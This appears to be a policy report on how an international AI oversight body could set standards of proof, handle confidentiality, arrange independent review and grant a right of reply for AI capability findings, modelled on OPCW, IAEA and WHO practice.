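In practice the team has claimed stronger support for its findings than its standard requires. It described its conclusions on Ltamenah as the only ones it could reasonably reach, and on Kafr Zeita it could find no other plausible explanation for the evidence. The International Criminal Court doesn't require that much for an arrest warrant. A reader who sees only the phrase "reasonable grounds" would therefore underestimate the case. Critics of the Ltamenah report took that wording as a sign that the team was unsure.

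Findings from different bodies are also hard to compare. The Trench, a blog on chemical weapons, recounts that an earlier joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had been "confident" that Syria was responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It isn't obvious whether "confident" means more than "reasonable grounds" or is just different drafters' wording. An AI secretariat could avoid this confusion by stating the minimum standard of proof it must meet and, separately, how far the evidence exceeds it.

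The OPCW uses several levels of secrecy. Its public report on Kafr Zeita blacks out the names of individuals, including that of the president who fled Syria in December 2024, although his name is widely known. All member states can read the redacted paragraphs in a classified annex. The investigation team keeps most of the underlying material under the OPCW's highest classification, which limits access to people who need to know, and can pass it to a UN mechanism that prepares criminal cases.

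### What the IAEA tells whom

The IAEA keeps what its inspectors learn confidential by default. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, is the basis for its agreements with most states. Under it, the IAEA may not publish this information or share it with anyone except the Board of Governors and staff who need it for their work. The IAEA can publish even summaries of the nuclear material it safeguards only if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. These rules are meant to protect commercial and industrial secrets, which AI developers also have.

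Yet the model agreement is stricter about uncertainty than the OPCW's practice. For each accounting area, such as one section of a plant, the inspectors' technical conclusion must state the amount of material unaccounted for and "the limits of accuracy" of the figures. The amount is what the books imply minus what the measurements show:

*material unaccounted for* = (*opening stock* + *receipts*) − (*shipments* + *closing stock*)

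Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and measures 518 kg at the end. Two kilograms are unaccounted for. If that figure is accurate to within 3 kg, the true loss could be up to 5 kg, which is reassuring because the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. If it is accurate only to within 10 kg, the loss could be up to 12 kg, and the result is no longer reassuring. For AI, the equivalent figures would be a score, its margin of error and its distance from the threshold.

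The IAEA reports these technical conclusions to the state concerned. It also draws separate, broader conclusions each year about whole countries. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes how the staff reach the broader conclusions. An evaluation group for each state assesses all the information the agency holds and writes a report. A division director reviews the report, and then an internal committee reviews it and makes a recommendation to the director-general. The director-general presents the conclusions to the board in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report.

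The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. For 2024, according to the agency's own summary, the staff concluded for 75 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Those states had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, and the staff had looked for hidden material and were satisfied that there was none. For 61 other states with the protocol, the staff were not yet satisfied of this, so they vouched only for the material the states had declared.

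Sometimes the staff decline to draw a conclusion. They no longer draw one for states that still have an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, because that form limits their ability to verify, as the IAEA told its General Conference in 2025. Iran is the more serious case. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it "would not be able to conclude" that there had been no diversion (IAEA 2026). In June the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

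Under the model agreement, the board may report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state diverted anything. It can do so if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The board must take account of how much assurance the inspections gave and offer the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

Member states see much more of this than the public does. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna asked the board to release the Safeguards Statement for 2025 with its background and summary. Delegations make this request so that at least those parts are published. The released parts can be quite specific, and the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025) drew on them to describe the agency's unresolved questions about Iran. The board also releases some reports on single countries, as it did in March 2025 with an IAEA (2025)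 report on Iran.

The restrictions do not reliably keep reports confidential. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is marked "For official use only", but anyone can now read it online. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) quoted another confidential report that Reuters had seen. An AI agency should assume that anything it sends to all member states will reach the press, and probably the developer's competitors.

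Hibbs and colleagues criticize the IAEA for giving states its conclusions without a detailed account of how its evaluation groups avoid error and bias. Some states have also objected to the way the agency tailors inspections to each country. Hibbs and colleagues want the secretariat to explain its quality controls and performance measures, which they don't consider particularly sensitive. An AI agency could likewise publish its methods even when it must withhold what it learned about a given model.

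They also suggest that the IAEA repeat a point from one of its 2002 documents, that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. Early annual statements often included such a reservation. In the 1991 statement, written after the discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme, the IAEA admitted that states could break their agreements without being detected. A finding that an AI model lacks an ability needs the same warning, since better prompts may later reveal the ability.

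### How sure the secretariat should be

The costs of the two possible mistakes suggest a standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. Issuing the finding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not issuing it has an expected cost of *pM*. The finding is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

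If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Governments won't agree on exactly how bad each mistake is, but the formula shows that their choice of standard depends on how they weigh one against the other.

This section reuses the example of an invented model that solved 92 of 200 tasks in its first run and 108 in its second, against a threshold of 50%. If the random choice of tasks were the only source of error, and the staff had no other information, the chance that the model's true success rate exceeds 50% would be about 13% based on the first run alone and 87% based on the second alone. The percentages given for the standards of proof below are illustrative, because courts and treaties rarely specify any.

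| Standard | First run (13%) | Second run (87%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out the ability (above 5%) | Finding | Finding |
| Reasonable grounds to believe (no agreed figure) | Probably no finding | Finding |
| More likely than not (above 50%) | No finding | Finding |
| Near certainty (above 95%) | No finding | No finding |

Near certainty is a poor standard of proof for AI capability findings. A model may have been on sale for months before the evidence is that strong, and a finding does not send anyone to prison, as a criminal conviction can.

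The "cannot rule out" standard is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. Developers have applied it to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. The standard also removes the reward for obstruction. Under a reasonable-grounds standard, a developer that withholds its strongest version may escape a finding, but withholding makes a finding more likely when the secretariat only has to be unable to rule out the ability.

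The standard stops distinguishing between models as they improve. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability, and AISI's narrow cyber tasks have the same problem with the best models. When every leading model passes every available test, the staff can't rule out a dangerous ability in any of them. Governments would soon ignore a secretariat that issued the same warning about each new release. Drafters could limit the problem by requiring some positive evidence, such as a score near the threshold or a clear rise since the previous model.

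The staff may report that they cannot rule out an ability because a developer refused them access, as Iran has refused the IAEA, or because nobody has designed a hard enough test. They should have to state which reason applies, since the first problem requires access and the second requires research, and a developer that has cooperated fully shouldn't receive a finding that seems to accuse it of hiding something.

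A sensible treaty would probably use more than one standard of proof and match each to the consequences of the finding. "Cannot rule out" could be enough to prompt further testing or a meeting of states. If a finding automatically delayed a release, the staff should have to show that the model more likely than not has the ability. "Reasonable grounds", an intermediate standard, might suit a provisional finding that remains open to reply. These pairings are an inference, since no existing body has set standards for AI findings, but they follow the reasoning the OPCW's team uses to defend its own modest standard.

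When the agency's staff test a model for an ability and do not find it, the published finding should usually say only that they did not find it, and specify the tools and budget they used. Most tests cannot show that the model lacks the ability. Knowing the tools and budget lets readers judge whether a well-funded attacker would have done better.

### What a finding should contain, and who should read it

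McCaslin and colleagues' checklist covers much of what a reasoned finding needs, such as the number of tasks, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and a human comparison. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks and say it would be easy to extend to other fields. But it measures how well evaluators report their tests, and a well-reported test can still be a bad one. An AI agency should add rival explanations and the evidence against each, as the OPCW's team did, and a fixed place to state the limits of accuracy, as the IAEA does. The proposal below combines all three.

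| Contents | Public version | What to hold back, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, threshold and standard of proof | In full | Nothing |
| Model version, safeguards active during testing and access the staff received | In full | Details of how the developer trained it: sealed annex |
| Tasks, and why they stand in for the ability | Number, type and a harmless example | The remaining tasks: sealed annex |
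| Elicitation | Computing budget, number of attempts and general method | Prompts and tools that worked: sealed annex |
| Results | All runs, margins of error, agreement between graders and human comparison | Results by type of task: states only |
| Rival explanations, such as remembered answers or marking errors | Each one, and why the staff rejected it | The developer's confidential evidence: sealed annex |
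| Inference from the tests to the world | The argument in general terms | Sectors most at risk: states only. The steps of an attack: sealed annex |
| What would change the finding | In full, and whether the staff fixed it before testing | Nothing |
| Disagreements among staff, and replies | In full apart from secrets | Secrets: sealed annex |
| List of omissions | The kind of material and the reason for each omission | Nothing |

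The version for states would help governments prepare without telling them how to carry out an attack. The OPCW can show its redacted paragraphs to every member because they contain names. But sending a hundred governments a method for getting a model to design a pathogen would spread the danger that the agency exists to contain. That method belongs in a sealed annex, open only to a few cleared staff and scientific reviewers. Sealing the tasks also prevents future models from training on the answers.

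Some material can stay with the developer. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, as long as it remains available for further examination. An AI treaty could do the same for model weights and training methods. The annex would then record what the inspectors examined, when and where, so that a reviewer could examine it again.

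Staff can hide a poor argument in a sealed annex. To guard against this, McCaslin and colleagues propose giving the omitted details to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report. METR has done something similar with Anthropic's risk reports. In its pilot review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions and judged that, on balance, the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions. It also saw the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not passed a threshold for autonomy.

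METR (2026) repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, and then reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public material it used, including five passages missing from the public text, so outsiders know roughly how much material they can't see. In Anthropic's report, by contrast, one entry in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

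This arrangement is limited because METR relied on the developer's cooperation and, as its October 2026 assessment showed, on what the developer was willing to leave unredacted. For an international secretariat, the treaty would need to settle who decides on redactions, because a developer that could black out any passage could remove all the reasons for a finding. The developer might propose redactions and the secretariat decide on them, while an independent reviewer reports publicly on whether the omissions make the conclusion look stronger or weaker than the full evidence does.

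## Independent scientific review

Published reasons let a reader follow the secretariat's argument from the test results to the finding, but they don't show whether the results are right. Someone outside the team has to check that by repeating the tests, questioning the evidence before the director-general acts on it, or examining how the staff work in general. International organisations already use each of these checks, though a single organisation seldom uses all three.

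| Kind of review | When it happens | Question for the reviewers | Existing example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Before a finding, or after a challenge | Does another laboratory get the same result? | OPCW and IAEA laboratory networks | A blind spot that both laboratories share |
| Expert advice | After the evidence is in, before the decision | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | WHO Emergency Committee | Errors in data that the panel takes on trust |
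| Audit of method | Months or years later | Do the staff's methods work? | IAEA and OPCW advisory groups, laboratory accreditation | A single mistake in a single case |

### Two laboratories and a blank

The OPCW has the most developed system of replication. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state's representatives normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion to test for itself. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, a poster from about 2014, the inspectors then split the sample into eight portions, give one to the state, use two on site and set five aside. If the sample needs off-site analysis, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must do it.

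The OPCW's own laboratory recodes the samples before sending them to designated laboratories, as conference slides by Atas show. Each designated laboratory receives three unlabelled containers, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. One holds the real sample, one a control and one a blank. If a laboratory reports sarin in the blank, the secretariat learns of contaminated equipment or poor judgment there before it relies on the result. The final report must describe the equipment and methods that the laboratories used.

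To get and keep its designation, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must repeatedly pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which it looks for chemicals that another laboratory has hidden in samples. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States. Four are suspended and cannot receive real samples. The grades suggest that these are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

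OPCW (2025) describes one such test, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples, and a Brazilian army laboratory marked the answers. The participants discussed the preliminary marks at a meeting and had two weeks to comment on them. Only 7 of the 24 regular participants identified all eight hidden chemicals. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before entering the next test.

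The results also show that replication can fail to catch an error. Sixteen laboratories submitted reports that missed something, and all 16 missed the same chemical, an obscure compound labelled G. Fourteen of the regular participants are on the 2026 list of designated laboratories, and seven of those missed G. If the OPCW had picked two of the 14 at random, the chance that both would miss G was 7/14 × 6/13, or about 23%. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation that the compound was absent. Two teams of AI evaluators who learned the same elicitation methods could likewise make the same mistake.

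The grading also penalises false positives more heavily than misses. A laboratory that misses one chemical out of eight gets a B, but one that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F. OPCW (2022) reported that ten participants in the 2022 test found every chemical and three failed because of false positives. This severity makes sense for the OPCW, whose laboratory results can support an accusation against a government. An AI agency that worries more about missed dangers would have to grade its laboratories differently, or they would become too cautious about reporting a capability.

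The director-general chooses which laboratories work on a case, and the organisation does not publicly disclose the choice, as OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* confirms. This secrecy protects the chemists from pressure, but outsiders can't check the choice, so a sceptical government has to trust that the director-general didn't pick two laboratories from friendly states.

The IAEA uses its network in a similar way. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cloths, which pick up particles that can reveal undeclared work. Staff remove the names of the country and place from each sample, so laboratories can't easily favour an ally. They then screen the sample for radioactivity and send it to laboratories in member states. The IAEA also includes quality-control samples that the laboratories cannot tell from real ones. It lists laboratories in nine countries, including Russia and the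 United States.

### Testing an AI model twice

For an AI model, the equivalent would be blind re-testing by a second institute with equal access. No treaty provides for this yet, so the details here are inferred from the chemical and nuclear cases.

Equal access means the same checkpoint, with the same safeguards on or off, the same computing budget and the same help from the developer. Without it, nobody can draw a conclusion from a lower score at the second institute. Someone must also keep the checkpoint available, because developers update and withdraw models. Unlike chemical samples, which decay in storage, a stored copy of a model's weights stays exactly as it was.

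Blindness is harder to achieve. The second institute can easily work without knowing the first institute's score, and it should, because evaluators who know they are expected to find 54% may stop adjusting their prompts when they reach it. But hiding the model's identity may be impossible, since models often name their maker or have a recognisable style. The agency could still borrow the idea of the blank by giving the institute three models under code names, the one in question and two older ones, of which one is known to have the ability and the other to lack it. If the institute's tests can't tell the two older models apart, its verdict on the new one is worthless.

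The institutes should repeat the first team's test and also design their own, two checks that people often confuse. Rerunning the first team's tasks and code shows whether the team made a mistake in carrying out or marking the test. Writing new tasks and choosing new prompts shows whether the conclusion depends on the team's choices. The rerun takes little time or money, but it repeats every flaw in the tasks. Only the new test could show that the first team stopped trying to draw out the model's abilities too early.

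If each institute writes its own 200 tasks and the model's true success rate is about 50%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between the two independent scores then has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, so the scores could differ by almost 10 points through luck alone. If both institutes use the same 200 tasks, the choice of tasks affects both scores equally, and a gap of 10 points would point to a real difference in prompts, tools or marking. The American and British institutes' scores for Llama in the 2024 pilot were 9.4 points apart on the same test, and their methods did differ.

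When two chemical laboratories disagree, the OPCW has reason to doubt the positive result. With AI models, the higher score often deserves more weight, because a team can fail to bring out an ability the model has. But taking the higher of two scores creates an upward bias. If two teams are equally good, the higher of their scores will exceed the true rate by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 2 points in this example. The remedy is to run the higher-scoring method once on tasks that neither team has seen.

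### Advice before a decision

Replication can confirm that a model solved 108 of 200 tasks, but deciding whether that score shows a danger outside the laboratory takes judgment, and organisations tend to turn to panels for that. The most prominent is the WHO's Emergency Committee, which the director-general convenes for each outbreak. Its members come from a standing roster of experts or from other WHO panels, along with an expert nominated by the affected state (WHO, 2023). That state may also put its views to the committee. Members advise on whether to declare an international emergency, when to end it and what to recommend to governments in the meantime.

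WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* publicly lists the names and employers of the committee members who advised on the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. The chair was a retired director of WHO's own vaccines department, and the other members included university professors and the chief epidemiologist of China's disease control centre. Before each meeting an ethics officer asked everyone about conflicts of interest and found none.

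The committee first met on 23 June 2022, when countries had reported 3,040 cases. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that the members agreed by consensus to advise against declaring an emergency, though a few held differing views. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed the advice. The members also listed developments that should prompt a new assessment, such as faster growth in cases over the next 21 days, more severe illness, or more cases among pregnant women and children. This was sensible because it made it harder for anyone to change the criteria later.

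By the second meeting, on 21 July, the count had risen to 14,533 cases in 72 countries. But WHO (2022) reported that only two of the nine considerations from June had changed significantly, and that the secretariat's rating of the risk had not changed. This time the members could not agree, but Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

He explained his decision at a press conference (transcript in WHO 2022). The health regulations required him to weigh five things: information from the affected countries, the legal criteria for an emergency, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, spread and interference with international traffic. When a reporter asked how the members had divided, he said that nine had opposed a declaration and six had favoured it, compared with eleven and three in June. He called himself a "tie-breaker", although the committee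 was not tied and he sided with the minority. He had the power to do this because the committee only advises. Another reporter said that this was the first such declaration without a committee's recommendation since the regulations were adopted in 2005.

The WHO published the members' arguments on both sides without saying who had made them. This is the best feature of the process, because readers could see that the experts were divided and why. It also reveals a problem, because many of the arguments were about what a declaration would do rather than about the outbreak. Some members wanted a declaration because it would bring in money and political attention. Others opposed one because it might increase stigma against gay men or create unnecessary demand for vaccines. These are serious considerations, but virology can't settle them.

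An AI panel would face the same temptation, so the treaty should ask it only whether the evidence supports the finding. The treaty should also set the standard of review, meaning how closely the panel re-examines the staff's work. For a panel that meets for a few days, the best standard seems to be whether a reasonable expert could reach the same conclusion from the evidence, provided that another laboratory has already repeated the measurements. Checking only that the staff followed their own protocol would let through a badly designed test that they had carried out perfectly. Deciding the whole question afresh would give the staff's job to people with less time and less data.

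Tedros hasn't made a habit of overruling the experts since the mpox split. He declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024 on a committee's advice, according to *Public health round-up* (2024). Governments have since tightened the rules on openness. Under a change described in the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, the director-general must share the supporting evidence and the committee's composition with all states party to the regulations. A WHO circular to those states confirms that the amendments have entered into force.

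### How often reviewers agree

Fifteen different experts might have reversed the 9–6 split. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested how much decisions depend on the choice of reviewers by sending 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

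Those disagreement rates are high, given that most papers are rejected. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2014 organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later compared reviewers' scores with the citations the papers went on to receive. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Similarly, an agency's review panel would probably catch a finding with no real support, but its verdict on a finding near the threshold would depend a good deal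 on who was on the panel.

The problem is probably smaller for capability findings than for NeurIPS papers. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is novel and important, which is partly a matter of taste, and papers compete for a limited number of places. Whether a model can break into a defended network is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows the answer.

Larger panels help if the members make different mistakes. If each member has a 70% chance of being right about a hard case, and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%. The errors of experts who have read the same briefing and listened to the same confident chair are not independent. Members should write down their verdicts and reasons before they discuss the case. The agency should also publish the tally, because governments should treat a five-to-four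 finding differently from a unanimous one and can't tell them apart from the result alone.

### Whether AI could do the reviewing

Panels are slow, and AI companies release new models every few months. Current evidence is discouraging about using AI reviewers instead where judgment matters most. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50 to 70%, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

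Newer models have not closed the gap. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. These models can solve research mathematics, so this kind of judgment doesn't seem to come with general ability.

The test concerns judging which research idea is more promising, but much of a reviewer's work is more mechanical. An AI system can rerun the scoring code and search thousands of transcripts for suspicious-looking successes. It can also solve the test problems to expose errors in the answer key, as GPT-6 Astra did in Chandra and colleagues' physics test. It would be sensible for AI systems to flag possible errors within hours and for human experts to decide which ones matter.

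If the secretariat uses one company's AI model to review a finding about that company's next model, or about a rival's, it will invite suspicions of bias that it cannot easily disprove. Using reviewer models from several developers would help a little, but models trained on similar text may still share blind spots, as the chemists did with compound G.

### Auditing the methods

The IAEA and the OPCW both have standing groups of scientists who look at methods in general. The IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation dates from 1975. The director-general appoints its members, who advise him on how inspectors should work. In its early years the group helped to define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, including the figure of 8 kg for plutonium. Decisions like that affect every later conclusion about every country, so they may matter more than the review of any single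 case.

The OPCW's director-general appoints the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from candidates nominated by states. In one study for the director-general, the board reviewed how chemical samples break down in storage and questioned chemists at nine designated laboratories. Investigators can use the findings when they open samples that have been stored for years.

Neither body is a true auditor, because both advise the official whose staff they would be auditing and neither routinely reopens findings about particular states. The IAEA's group also gives most of its advice in private. Accreditation comes closer to an audit. The Dutch accreditation council checks the OPCW's laboratory against international standards. In the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), the secretariat reported that the laboratory had two internal audits that year but no external one,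 because the Dutch council was satisfied enough to reduce its supervision. Accreditors can confirm that a laboratory calibrates its instruments and keeps proper records, but they are less likely to notice if it is measuring the wrong thing.

An AI agency could audit its findings more thoroughly because it could retest old models. Suppose its staff reported in 2028 that they had not found a dangerous ability in a model. In 2030, auditors could test the stored checkpoint with better tools to see whether the ability had been there all along. After several years, they would know how often the staff had missed something. They could also check the staff's confidence. If the staff had assigned a probability of 80% to each of 50 findings, about 40 should have turned out to be right. Chemists and nuclear inspectors rarely get such a clear second look, because the evidence decays or the state cleans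 up the site.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is a possible body for this review. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. But its job is limited to assessing existing research without telling governments what to do. The panel published its second thematic brief on 22 November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel advised countries on whether to use existing AI systems, adapt open models or build their own.

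That is far from testing whether a model can design a pathogen. The panel has no laboratory and no right to see developers' secrets. It also released the brief to the public, whereas a reviewer would often have to work from a sealed annex. Under its present mandate, the panel could review the secretariat's published methods every year or two, and perhaps suggest names for a roster of reviewers. To review individual findings, it would need new powers, money and security clearances from states, and this change might compromise its standing as a neutral summariser of science.

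### When the staff disagree: Douma

Some of the best-informed critics of a finding work for the secretariat. The OPCW's investigation of an attack on Douma, near Damascus, shows what can happen when an organisation has no good way to handle their criticism.

Dozens of people died in Douma on 7 April 2018, while Syrian government forces were attacking the town. Two gas cylinders lay in damaged buildings, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission, which had no mandate to say who was responsible, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

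Two months later an internal engineering assessment by the inspector Ian Henderson leaked. He thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would mean that somebody had staged the scene. A second inspector, who had worked on the mission's interim report, complained that managers had altered it in misleading ways. He argued that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which could have come from ordinary sources such as bleach, and that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. WikiLeaks published emails and drafts showing that the dispute had been bitter.

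The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the breach of confidentiality, and the investigators reported in February 2020. They concluded that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and that the second inspector had left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the two men could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views. Henderson disputed the account of his role, and he had examined the cylinders in Douma. Either way, an inquiry into leaks could not establish how the cylinders had got there.

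Later work has strongly contradicted the dissenters' scientific claims. The mission had already obtained analyses from three outside experts, who found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from a height. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team considered and rejected the staging theory. Drawing on 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, it concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that 43 named people had died. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medics who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that officials had pressed them to deny there had been a chemical attack.

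The dissenters had a better case on procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to attach "differing observations" to an ordinary inspection report, but the fact-finding mission had a separate mandate, and its final report had no such annex. In October 2019 a group that included the former director-general José Bustani asked the OPCW to let all the Douma inspectors present their differing observations to member states. The organisation never asked its Scientific Advisory Board to address the dispute publicly. If it had published Henderson's assessment in March 2019 beside the three experts' analyses, readers could have compared them. Instead his paper was leaked, and Russia and Syria spent years citing it as proof of a cover-up.

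An AI secretariat will have disputes like this, because evaluators already disagree about what their results mean. Suppose two members of a team of seven think that a model solved the hardest tasks only because it had seen the answers in training. They should be able to say so in an annex, with the majority's reply printed next to it. The secretariat could send a dispute about a measurement to a second laboratory, and the panel could hear both sides of a dispute about what the measurement implies. Staff would need protection from dismissal for using this procedure, and having it would give them less of an excuse for leaking.

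Any government that dislikes a finding will quote the published annex against it, however weak the annex is. But a leaked annex would be more effective, because a leak would make the secretariat look as if it had something to hide.

### Reviewers who work with developers

Most of the people who best understand how to test frontier models work or used to work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for access and contracts. An agency that excluded everyone with a connection to the industry could end up with reviewers who have never tested a frontier model. The EU's panel of independent scientific experts and the outside evaluators whom some companies now host in their offices are two different compromises between expertise and independence.

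The WHO asks each expert about personal, professional, financial, intellectual and commercial interests before the meeting. This would be a start for AI, but a panel of fifteen AI experts would almost certainly include some with conflicts. Employees of the assessed developer shouldn't vote, and neither should employees of a rival, who may gain if the launch is late. Shares and pending job offers matter as well as salaries. The agency could still call people with these conflicts as witnesses, so that the panel can learn from the company's engineers without giving them a say in the outcome.

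An institute that earns most of its income from testing models for developers will be reluctant to upset them. The agency should therefore choose the reviewers' institute itself and pay for the review from its own budget.

The chemical laboratories offer a more hopeful model, because their results are credible even though hardly anyone would call the laboratories independent. Many belong to defence ministries, and several work for governments that accuse each other of using chemical weapons. Their results are credible mainly because of the procedure. The chemist doesn't know which container holds the real sample, another laboratory analyses the same material, and the OPCW regularly tests whether both can find chemicals it has hidden in samples. An AI agency that can't find enough impartial experts could use the same methods for its measurements. They would be much less useful for a panel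 deciding what a test score implies for a real power grid, because nobody can slip in a question whose right answer is already known. For that panel, the agency would have to choose members with different ties and publish both those ties and how each member voted.

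## The right of reply for assessed states

A government sometimes knows a fact that no outside reviewer could work out. When IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a site near Abadeh, in Iran, they could not tell from the samples whether the uranium came from secret weapons work or, as Iran later told them, from the laboratory of an old mine. A right of reply lets the assessed state supply such facts. It entitles the state to see the case, answer it before the finding is final and have the answer recorded. The IAEA, the OPCW and the WHO each grant parts of this right, with deadlines ranging from 48 hours to none.

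### Questions before conclusions at the IAEA

A state first gets a chance to reply when inspectors find a discrepancy, such as a building whose declared use doesn't match what they have seen. Article 4.d of the model additional protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires the IAEA to give the state an opportunity to clarify the matter. This normally happens before inspectors ask to visit, but they can visit first if the staff think a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, the IAEA "shall not draw any conclusions about the question or inconsistency" until the state has had that opportunity (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

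For most visits under the protocol, the state gets at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If inspectors are already working at a site and want to see another part of it, two hours' notice is enough. The IAEA must tell the state its results on a question within 30 days of establishing them. Article 4.d sets no deadline for the state's answer. It guarantees only an opportunity to answer, so the staff can still draw a conclusion if the state has had that opportunity and doesn't answer.

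The state gets another chance to reply if the matter reaches the IAEA's Board of Governors. If the board means to report the state to the Security Council because the agency can't verify its nuclear material, paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement obliges the board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance". A state can also ask the board to consider how the agreement applies to it, and the board must invite the state to join that discussion. But if the board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can demand that action at once, even during a formal dispute.

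The earlier chance to reply is probably more useful to the state. When a state replies under Article 4.d, the staff have not yet taken a position, and a good answer may end the matter without any other government hearing of it. By the time the board meets, the director-general has put a view in writing and diplomats have instructions from their governments.

### Thirty days at the OPCW

The OPCW's rules are much more exact. During a routine inspection of a chemical plant, the state's representatives may watch everything the inspectors do and receive copies of the data they gather, so few of the findings should surprise the state. The representatives may also object that a question to the plant's staff is irrelevant. The lead inspector can then insist on the question and put it in writing.

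Under the Verification Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors meet the state's representatives within 24 hours of finishing an inspection. They hand over their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of the samples and documents they are taking away. A representative of the state countersigns to show that the state has taken note of the findings, without having to agree with them. The inspectors must finish their report within 10 days of the inspection and give it to the state immediately. Any written comments from the state are annexed to the report, which must reach the director-general within 30 days of the inspection. If the report leaves something uncertain, the director-general asks the state to clarify it, and informs the Executive Council if that fails.

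Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of breaking the convention. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules would work. Part X of the OPCW's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the accuser to describe the suspected breach and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, and the director-general forwards it to both states and the council. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30.

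In the roughly ten days between the two, the state can propose changes to the draft and point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The secretariat must adopt the changes "wherever possible", but it decides what is possible.

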